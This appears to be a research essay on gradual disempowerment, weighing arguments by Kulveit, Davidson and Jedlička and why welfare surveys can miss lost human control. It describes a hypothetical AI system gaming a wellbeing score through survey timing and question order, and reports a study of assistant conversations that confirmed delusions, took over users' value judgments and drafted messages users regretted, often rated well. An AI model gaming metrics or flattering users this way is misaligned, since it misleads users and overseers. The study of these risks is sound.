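# Detecting loss of human control while reported wellbeing keeps rising

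## How people could lose influence while their lives improve

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. By October 2026 it had appeared in the general press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

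Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence as companies, ministries and households hand work over to machines, one task at a time, because the machines do it better or more cheaply than people. This could happen without an AI system that seeks power, and without the fairly abrupt event in most earlier accounts of danger from AI, where AI systems outmanoeuvre the people and institutions in charge of them.

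People may well gain from each of these steps, which makes the loss hard to detect. Governments usually consult welfare measures, such as income, health, mood and life satisfaction, which track how well people's lives go. These can rise for years while scores fall on control measures, which track what people can change, refuse, leave or check, whether or not they use the ability.

### Why institutions serve people at all

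Economies and governments are too large for any individual to steer, and they have started wars and poisoned rivers. Yet over the long run, people living under them have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and by choosing which firms to buy from. The other is that governments and firms depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, as well as clerks and soldiers who carry out its orders, and a firm needs workers. If a government treats these people badly enough, they strike, emigrate, hide their income or refuse orders, so it has a continuing reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less content.

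AI can remove institutions' dependence on people while leaving people's formal controls over them in place. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits rather than its citizens' labour has little incentive to give those citizens representation. States that rely on oil revenue are the closest existing case. The same change can happen in culture, where machines may come to supply most of the art, argument and even companionship.

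People would hand decisions to AI mostly because doing so works. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a sequence in which the early adopters are a financial firm whose AI outtrades its rivals and politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections. They succeed, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it.

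People also cannot easily use one kind of power to protect another. Suppose a majority of voters wants a law that preserves human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they win, they profit more and can spend more the next time. Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on these links between the economy, culture and the state, because without them each might correct problems in the others.

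The boldest step in the argument is Kulveit and colleagues' historical claim that institutions' service to human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". "Only" may be too strong, since rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners vote, and have working children who vote too, so the example can't separate the effect of the state's dependence on people from the effect of explicit control through voting. It seems safer to treat dependence as one of several things that keep institutions serving people, and to expect that without it, that service would depend more on the others.

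### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose influence in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, they stay well off or grow richer but lose their share of influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. Welfare measures would show absolute disempowerment at once, as hunger, illness and fear. Relative disempowerment can occur alongside rapid growth, good public services and safe streets, because the systems that displace people also produce more and administer better.

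In an invented country of ten million people, taxes on wages pay for most of the budget, and a port strike can force a minister to negotiate within a week. Twenty years later, AI companies pay nearly all the tax. Average income has doubled, the wait for an operation has fallen from four months to four days, burglary is rare, and average life satisfaction has risen from 6.8 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. Elections still take place on schedule. But the ports run without dockers, so nobody can strike there, and three governments in a row have promised to change how the housing system allots flats and have failed, because no official can alter the software without breaking something else.

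Any index built from welfare measures would rank this country near the top of the world. Its people might even be right to prefer their present lives to their old ones, but they have lost the means to insist on anything. A commenter on an essay by Tom Davidson, a critic of the argument, observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the citizens' economic usefulness. This is a rough generalisation with some dreadful exceptions, but if it is even partly true, relative disempowerment removes a protection against absolute disempowerment while the welfare figures are still good.

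### What it means to be in control

Writers on AI often use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. That definition is too narrow for the invented country, where the software does roughly what the ministries bought it to do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and then achieve them reliably. A goal here is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states.

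One condition rules out control of a lottery win, because an honest player cannot bring one about reliably. The other rules out control of the sunrise, which arrives every morning but would do so whatever anyone did. This second condition matters a good deal for detecting loss of control. If the clinics in the invented country run well regardless of what patients, voters or councillors do, those people get the care they want without controlling it.

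Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or group, at a particular level. A housing ministry can be in control of a city's flats while the tenants are not. A passenger who lets a navigation system choose the route but still chooses the destination gives up little control. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges become less able to decide cases well even though no AI system has taken over their role.

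Chin and colleagues let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal, so their definition does not by itself produce a number. Anyone who wants to measure control has to decide what both terms mean and specify whose control they are measuring.

Some forty years earlier, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had distinguished what welfare measures track from what control measures track. Sen (1985), *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, separates a person's wellbeing, which is how well their own life goes, from their agency, which concerns the goals they have reason to pursue. Those goals may have nothing to do with their own comfort. A campaigner who gives up sleep and salary to stop a dam is exercising agency at the expense of wellbeing. Sen holds that neither perspective "can subsume the other". He also distinguishes achieving something from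 being free to achieve it, and Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains how the two distinctions together give a grid of four cells. The invented country does very well on achieved wellbeing and badly on the freedom to pursue agency goals. Pettit (2001) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's complaint that Sen's picture of people is too "athletic", as though faring well counted for little when someone else did the looking after. The complaint is a useful warning against designing a control measure that rewards exertion. A patient in a good hospital is not worse off for having lain still, so the measure should register whether the patient could have refused the treatment or gone elsewhere.

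### Would all of humanity lose influence, or most of it?

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people may lose influence but doubts that everyone will. He argues that if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims of the people they work for, some people must still hold power. When machines do all the work, wages disappear, and the income that labour used to earn goes to the machines' human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could be copied so easily that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Wealth would become highly concentrated among people, but humanity's total would not shrink.

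Davidson reasons similarly about politics. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful and extremely capable AI advisers to warn them, and strong selfish reasons not to compete until they had all lost power. He guesses that a world in which every human loses influence despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is far more pessimistic. In an interview recorded in August 2025, he argued that humans could lose control of the future even with alignment solved. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. Both figures are personal judgments, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

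Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that shares and tax transfers are worth something only while a state enforces them, so a population that lives on them depends on the state more than a population of workers does. According to another reply, a worker who loses their savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power, citing Britain's tax authority, which still bears the King's name and descends from bodies that collected customs from around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in those customs and could spend the proceeds, while the present king has almost no say and can spend almost none of them. Someone else in the thread objected that English kings did notice their loss of power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example therefore shows that a king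 can keep his title without its former power, but it is poor evidence that such a loss goes unnoticed.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about how much protection "aligned" AI would give. Kulveit counts an AI system as aligned in the ordinary sense if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with such systems. Davidson disagrees, and says that with systems of that quality he would worry much less about this risk than about power-seeking AI. Kulveit also asks whom the AI would be aligned to. He argues that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials end up approving what they cannot judge, and if it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials would not see this coming and adjust the system's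 goals. He also tries to make the best case against his own view, in which companies stop selling truthful AI because flattering AI sells better, and so leave even their own leaders without honest advice. He finds this case more convincing than he expected, but still not likely.

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it might even increase their effective control. That is possible, so a sensible measure would not count every delegated decision as a loss, and would distinguish delegations that people can take back from those they cannot. He also suggests leaving the problem until it appears, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. This assumes that somebody can see it appear. In the invented country, a government that watched incomes, waiting times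 and life satisfaction would have found no reason to respond in any of the twenty years.

Some writers expect ordinary politics to cope with gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents and holding someone liable for them, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The citizens of the invented country have all of these powers and have used them on the housing system three times. Still, both sides have to support their claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain why the available means of correction fail, including when the technology behaves as its operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such failure, but finding out whether it is happening in a given country requires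 measurement.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback loops in which each loss makes the next more likely, and leave out the resistance seen in real societies. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also thinks a single worldwide decline in human influence is improbable because countries differ. The European Union has long protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied on voluntary rules. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

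Jedlička is right that the original argument says little about conflict, and a forecast that leaves out revolt is incomplete. But his historical cases fit relative disempowerment poorly. The machine-breakers were under economic pressure, and he expects resistance to come from people who experience AI mainly as lost jobs, exclusion or lost autonomy, in places where redistribution or other protections have not made up for it. The invented country has redistributed generously. He also stresses that people act more on how they interpret their situation than on the situation itself, and a public that hears every year that life has improved has less to be angry about. Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, might still make people angry, but only if they perceive the threat. Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual course for a long time before unrest broke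 out, seemingly without warning.

### Whose influence to measure

Kulveit and Davidson disagree about where influence would end up, but they agree that most people could lose it in much the same way, as their labour stops mattering to those who govern and employ them. For anyone who isn't a head of state or a large shareholder, the difference between the two outcomes may be slight. A method that detects the loss of most people's influence is therefore worth having whichever of them is right. It would also be useful if Jedlička is right, because it could show a loss of control in the quiet years before a revolt.

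The disagreement does affect what to count. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and the state. Comparing humans with machines makes sense if the fear is that humanity as a whole will lose out, but it would miss Davidson's outcome. If four hundred people owned every AI company in the invented country, the human share of its capital would still be 100 per cent, as it was at the start. That figure would not show that the other 9,999,600 citizens owned none of those companies.

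## Why reported wellbeing can rise as control falls

Average life satisfaction in the invented country rose from 6.8 to 7.5 over the twenty years in which its people lost most of their influence. This can happen even if people answer truthfully every year and statisticians average the answers correctly, because the usual survey questions are about how life is going and barely cover what people could change.

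### What the welfare measures record

Many statistical offices take the wording of their wellbeing questions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides the subject into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (moods and feelings) and eudaimonia (a sense of living well, with purpose, competence and autonomy). By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction, the main measure of life evaluation, in national household surveys. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words the question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and offices publish the average and the share of people who answer 4 or less.

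International happiness rankings use a ladder instead. Our World in Data explains that people rate their present life from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and that a country's score averages three years of answers. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*, scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and fell significantly in 41. Because scores rose in most countries, a rising score alone can't show whether a country is losing control.

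To measure mood, interviewers ask people how much of the previous day they felt happy, calm, worried or sad, again on a scale from 0 to 10. The "affect balance" is the average score for the positive feelings minus the average for the negative ones, so it ranges from −10 to +10. Someone who answers 7 for happy, 6 for calm, 3 for worried and 1 for sad has an affect balance of 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. The OECD recommends these questions only for large surveys, because any one person may have had an unusual day.

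The eudaimonia questions come closest to measuring control. People rate how worthwhile they find the things they do, and whether they agree with the statement "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life". A tenant in the invented country who wants a quiet flat and time for her garden can give this statement a 10, even though no tenant or official can change how the housing system allots flats. The statement covers only the parts of her own life that she cares about. It is also optional. The OECD's shortest recommended survey has three questions, on life satisfaction, worthwhile activity and pain, so an office with little room on its questionnaire would leave out the autonomy statement.

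The World Happiness Report uses "freedom to make life choices" as one of six factors to explain why countries' scores differ. This factor is based on a poll question about whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. It therefore measures perceived control, which may differ from the control people actually have.

The OECD treats income as separate from subjective wellbeing. Income figures record how much a household receives, so a dockworker's wage and a state payment of the same size count equally, even though the dockworker can help shut down a port by striking and the recipient of the payment has no similar power.

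### Large gains and slow losses

The simplest way for the two kinds of measure to part is that life gets better in some respects and worse in another, and the improvements are larger. Write the change in the life satisfaction score as

ΔS = a·ΔM + b·ΔC,

where M stands for material conditions, C for control, and a and b for how much each matters to people. In the invented country, doubled incomes and short hospital waits might have added 1.1 points while lost influence took away 0.4. The published figure would show only the net rise of 0.7.

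The score isn't wrong in this case, and people may even think the exchange a good one. To find the hidden 0.4, a researcher would need to compare regions or groups with similar material gains but different losses of control. For instance, two cities might have equal growth, but only one kept a housing office that could overrule the software. If residents of that city were more satisfied, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much the loss of control lowered satisfaction in the other. The comparison requires a measure of C that doesn't come from the satisfaction survey, so welfare data alone are not enough.

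People also get used to changes in their lives. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing AI assistants for long-term wellbeing, cites psychological research finding that short-term gains in wellbeing often fade as people habituate. The effects of some losses fade too. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that followed people through retirement. About 70 per cent reported little change in wellbeing, about 25 per cent dipped and then recovered, and about 5 per cent steadily improved. The samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, which may have made the results look more positive.

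A study that surveys the same people before and after a loss can show adaptation, where their satisfaction falls and then recovers while a measure of their control falls and stays down. But adaptation is far from universal. Chan and colleagues also report that unemployment does more harm the longer it lasts.

A gradual loss may never produce a visible dip. If the 0.4 points in the example disappeared evenly over twenty years, wellbeing would fall by 0.02 a year. In a survey of 5,000 people, the OECD's ideal minimum, with answers typically about two points from the average, chance alone would move the difference between two years' averages by about 0.04, twice the yearly loss. The total loss would be noticeable after twenty years if nothing else had changed, but nearly everything else would have changed too.

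### Wanting less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable as a model for adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit the options a person has. Elster distinguishes them from deliberate self-discipline, in which a person decides to want less and works at it. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it cannot reach them, and it does not notice the change.

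Shrinking preferences differ from getting used to a loss. Someone who has adapted to losing the vote may still want it back, whereas someone whose preferences have shrunk no longer thinks voting is worth the effort and so has no dissatisfaction about it to report to an interviewer.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen discussed a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows gave these answers because they had learned to expect little for themselves and judged their health by that standard, not because they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum described the reverse in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry district of southern India had not complained about malnutrition or the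 lack of clean water until a government programme informed them about other ways of living. They then became much more discontented, so the programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should consider what people are able to do and be, not only how content they are. This approach carries a real risk of condescension. Plenty of people find politics dull and would find it just as dull if their votes decided everything. If an outsider calls every modest wish "adaptive", no evidence could prove them wrong.

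Elster's work suggests that a fairer test is whether the preference reverses when the options return. A city could give a random sample of its tenants a real say over allotments for a year, with enough information to use it. If tenants who had called the matter unimportant turned up, argued and resisted losing their say afterwards, their earlier indifference probably came from having no say. If they stayed at home, they would probably have been indifferent anyway. A simpler version is to ask people what they would change if they could, before asking how satisfied they are, and to check whether their lists get shorter over the years as they lose options.

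### Numbers that change their meaning

People can start using the scale differently even when their lives and wishes stay the same. The ladder is particularly prone to this because its top is the best life a person can imagine for themselves. If people stop imagining a life in which they have any say over their city, the top represents a less good life than before, so they rate the same life higher.

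One of the OECD's optional questions helps to detect such a shift. Interviewers ask people how satisfied they were a year ago, as well as how satisfied they are now. Suppose a woman answered 6 last year and answers 7 today, but remembers last year as a 7. She sees no improvement in her life, so the extra point may come from a change in what she means by 7, or she may be misremembering last year. As a second check, researchers can have everyone rate the same written description, such as one of a tenant who has a warm flat but can't appeal against an order to move. If ratings of this description rise over ten years, either people are using the scale differently or they have come to care less about appeals. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, but both are useful to someone looking for lost control.

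Economists disagree about how much all this weakens the scores. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that a scale gives only the order of people's answers, so stretching some parts of it can reverse which group looks happier on average. The OECD (2025) discusses their argument in an annex on its choice of questions, and sides with their critics because the answers predict later events, such as people leaving jobs and marriages. That is a good reason to trust the scores for many purposes, but a weaker reason to trust a comparison across twenty years in which people's idea of a good life may have changed.

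A change in survey method can also look like a change in national wellbeing, because people give higher scores by telephone than face to face, and lower ones online. Fear can also raise scores where honest answers are dangerous.

### Feeling in control

In experiments with humans and animals, the psychologists Perlmuter and Monty reported that "the mere illusion of control" improved performance in a variety of situations. If the illusion has some of the benefits of real control, an institution can take away people's control and keep them content by leaving them something to adjust.

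A system can give people a false sense of control without anyone intending to deceive them. The invented country's housing system might let applicants rank ten features of a flat, see their ranking on a screen and change it whenever they like. Applicants would enjoy this and report that they had a say, but they had one only if a different ranking would have got them a different flat. An investigator can test this by submitting applications that differ only in their rankings, then comparing the results with what applicants believe. If most applicants think their ranking matters but it doesn't affect which flat they get, perceived control has replaced actual control. Surveying more people about how much control they feel they have would measure that perception more precisely, but wouldn't show whether it is accurate.

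### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control something. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Wellbeing scores are already becoming targets. The OECD reports that over half of its members have built them into national wellbeing programmes, which have fed into strategic planning and budgets.

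Suppose a ministry instructs the AI system that runs its services to raise reported life satisfaction. The system could shorten queues, but it could also send out the questionnaire just after a tax rebate or place the life satisfaction question after a cheerful one. The OECD advises putting that question near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions on income, political beliefs or discrimination, because earlier questions affect the answers. A system that tried thousands of arrangements and kept whichever scored best would end up using such effects even if nobody asked it to. It might also find that people are more satisfied when they hear less about how other countries do things.

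Anderson and colleagues describe the same problem in the training of AI assistants. Developers have raters compare pairs of answers, then train the system to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Developers want to improve people's lives over months or years, but those results arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on quick substitutes such as approval and engagement. Their argument concerns personal advice and user ratings of AI conversations, so applying it to a national statistic is an inference. The incentive is similar in both cases, though a statistical office can do much to block it by keeping its survey away from the ministry.

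To detect whether a system is inflating its wellbeing score, a separate office would run a second survey whose results the system neither receives nor is rewarded for. The two scores should move together at first. If the rewarded score then rises faster than the second one, or rises while sleep, illness and suicide rates get worse, the system is probably raising the score by some means other than improving lives. But if the system has made life more pleasant while taking decisions out of people's hands, both scores will rise together and comparing them will not reveal the loss of control.

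### If control makes people happy, wouldn't its loss show?

One objection to this argument is that control is a cause of wellbeing, as psychologists have long thought. If they are right, people who lose control will feel worse, and a country whose satisfaction keeps rising can't have lost much of it.

The best-known support comes from *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976), which tested the effect of giving residents of a Connecticut nursing home a little more control. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, and they received choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. The fourth-floor residents improved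 significantly more in alertness, active participation and general sense of wellbeing.

The experiment was weaker than its fame suggests. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so they were comparing one floor with another. A kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on either floor could have produced the same difference. Only 45 residents responded, a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

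The two psychologists returned after eighteen months and reported that fewer people had died in the group with more responsibility, 7 of 47 compared with 13 of 44. They reported a test statistic of 3.14, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but later corrected it to 1.74. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, reanalysed the data with a more ordinary test and also found no statistically significant difference. The odds of dying were still 2.4 times as high in the comparison group, so responsibility may have had an effect, but the study had too few people to tell. The correction called for "a more cautious interpretation", but hardly anyone noticed it. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in McKnight's, repeats a critic's count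 of 848 citations for the study and six for the correction.

Later trials of the same idea were no bigger. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a trial of 40 residents in three groups. The groups heard different messages about responsibility, and one also had a bird feeder to look after. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents with 14 others.

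Richard Schulz ran a more informative experiment, also published in 1976. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups and sent students to visit three of them. Residents in one group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Those in another knew the timetable but had no say in it. The third group had unannounced visits, and the fourth had none. Residents who chose their visits ended up healthier and happier than those with surprise visits or none, but no better off than those who knew when to expect someone. Predictability seemed to account for the whole benefit. A well-run automated service can be very predictable, so it might give people most of this benefit even if they control nothing.

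Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the study ended. The two groups that had benefited declined sharply once the visits stopped, while the other groups changed little. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten people, but it is an early example of wellbeing that was high only while someone else provided for it.

None of these experiments gave residents much power. They could water a plant or choose a visiting hour, while management still decided everything important. If such small concessions did improve wellbeing, that counts partly against the objection, because it means that control over small matters can keep people feeling well even as they lose control over large ones.

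### People who live without paid work

Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind, offer evidence on a far larger scale. Their review compares groups of people who already live without ordinary paid work, to learn how people might fare if AI did most of it. They chose the studies by their own judgement and don't claim to cover everything, but much of their evidence comes from large surveys that follow people for years and from natural experiments such as factory closures.

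Evidence on unemployment supports the objection. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs when plants closed had a 79 per cent higher death rate that year, and their death rate was still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. But some research finds that daily mood is about the same among people with and without jobs, because the unemployed spend more of the day at leisure and many people don't enjoy working. A government that tracked only mood might therefore miss mass unemployment.

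Like the unemployed, retired people don't work, yet over 90 per cent of them in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues attribute much of this difference to choice. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced out by illness, redundancy or the need to care for someone, and their wellbeing declines much as it does among the unemployed. People who retired by choice report better physical and mental health, even after researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who had to work for the money and would rather have been at home.

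These comparisons rely on people's own reports of whether they had a choice. Someone who is unhappy in retirement may be more likely to say it was forced on them, which would make choice look more important than it is. A worker who takes a good severance offer the year before the firm automates the whole department may sincerely call it a choice. The evidence is best read as showing that perceived control, the feeling of having chosen, protects wellbeing.

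Wellbeing can also improve without any gain in control. A German study followed unemployed people who reached retirement age and so stopped counting as unemployed. Their incomes and daily routines hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. A wider European study found a 23 per cent fall in depression when people passed the early retirement age. They were no more able to get a job than before, but people no longer expected them to have one. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, others in their household or many people in their region are also out of work, although the people around them who still have jobs sometimes feel worse.

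This is a problem for anyone who relies on satisfaction surveys to detect gradual disempowerment. If the whole population loses influence together, people have no luckier neighbours to compare themselves with, and they may gradually stop expecting citizens to have influence. They would also have agreed to most of the steps, since each brought a better service or a higher income. In both respects, they would be more like contented retirees than redundant workers. The objection holds for sudden, imposed and uneven losses such as mass redundancy, where a government should expect its welfare measures to fall, but it holds much less well for slow losses that everyone shares and nobody resents.

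Retirement also shows that a measure of wellbeing can miss a loss of ability. Studies that use differences in pension rules between countries find that retiring early causes a marked decline in memory and other mental abilities. Yet retired people's satisfaction stays high. Asking them how life was going would not have revealed the decline, which researchers found by giving them tests.

### Comfortable dependence

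Citizens of the Gulf monarchies come closest to the invented country. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries were happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, and that many young Gulf citizens preferred to wait unemployed for a government job.

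After oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments that cut subsidies on necessities met public protest, and often responded with more repression and tighter limits on civic life. Citizens who had depended on state wages struggled to move into private work, partly because they had come to expect better pay than private firms offered. Their high satisfaction in the good years had not reflected how little they could do if the terms changed. The case shows that people can be satisfied and dependent for decades, but it is limited as evidence because Gulf citizens had not recently lost political power, and comparing public with private employees can't show how lacking that power harmed them.

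Researchers can study this more closely in marriage by comparing people who have their own money with people who don't. Women with their own earnings are more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. So while a marriage is good, a wife without an income may be as content as one with a salary. She lacks an exit option, meaning an alternative she could move to without unbearable hardship, but asking how satisfied she is won't reveal this because she doesn't currently want to leave. Even in a lasting marriage, wellbeing depends on more than money. Husbands who depend entirely on their wives' earnings report more psychological discomfort than those who contribute about half.

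The harm from depending on a spouse's income becomes visible when the marriage ends. After a divorce past fifty, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because more women gave up paid work to bring up children. Income statistics record that fall only after the divorce, when a woman in her fifties has little time left to rebuild a career.

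## Satisfaction and loss of judgment in conversations with AI assistants

In a life satisfaction survey, a few thousand people rate their lives as a whole. Companies that run AI assistants have narrower but far more plentiful evidence in their records of conversations, which users can mark with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers with access to these records can examine whether a user liked a particular exchange and whether the user was giving up their own judgment in it.

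*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) did this for Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The potential for distortion is high because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but a good doctor doesn't turn that potential into harm.

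Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant supports a doubtful belief, and it is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether a partner is "toxic". Action distortion potential arises when users let it make decisions that depend on their own values. In some conversations, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

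### How the researchers counted

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as plain coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them so that the researchers did not have to read private exchanges.

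About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe reality distortion potential. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. Mild forms of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

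About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5 per cent. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. The potential was also higher when users were more vulnerable or more dependent on the assistant.

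The rates for the rarest problems are less precise than they look. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so whenever the right answer was none, mild or moderate. Fifty conversations are also too few to reveal a rare mistake. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce about two-thirds of the reported rate of severe reality distortion potential. The rates could also be too low, because a separate test on 5,000 conversations showed that the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates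 as precise. The difference in rates between conversations about relationships and those about software is more trustworthy because it is large.

Some conversations also showed signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action that they seemed to regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably minimums, since a person who regrets a message may never return to say so.

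### What users rated well

To study satisfaction, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three kinds, and for conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. It was lower only where the conversation showed signs, often regret, that users had acted against their values or accepted a value judgment that wasn't their own.

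This is the study's most important result for detecting lost judgment from satisfaction ratings. Someone who believes that their colleagues are spying on them, and is grateful to the assistant for confirming it, has no reason to complain. Ratings would therefore reflect only the harm that users notice, and conversations with unnoticed harm would be counted as good service.

The method produces some of this pattern. The classifier identifies regretted actions partly from expressions of regret, and a user who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identifies adopted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers never found a real example to check that classifier against.

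The result for disempowerment potential is less circular, but timing may bias it. The thumbs-up share rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over much the same period. Pooling all the months would therefore make flagged conversations look better liked even if users in any given month rated them no higher than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, but a comparison within each month would be a stronger check. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a less obliging answer. It is safer to conclude that users didn't mark flagged conversations down than that they preferred them because of their disempowerment potential.

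### A rise with no settled cause

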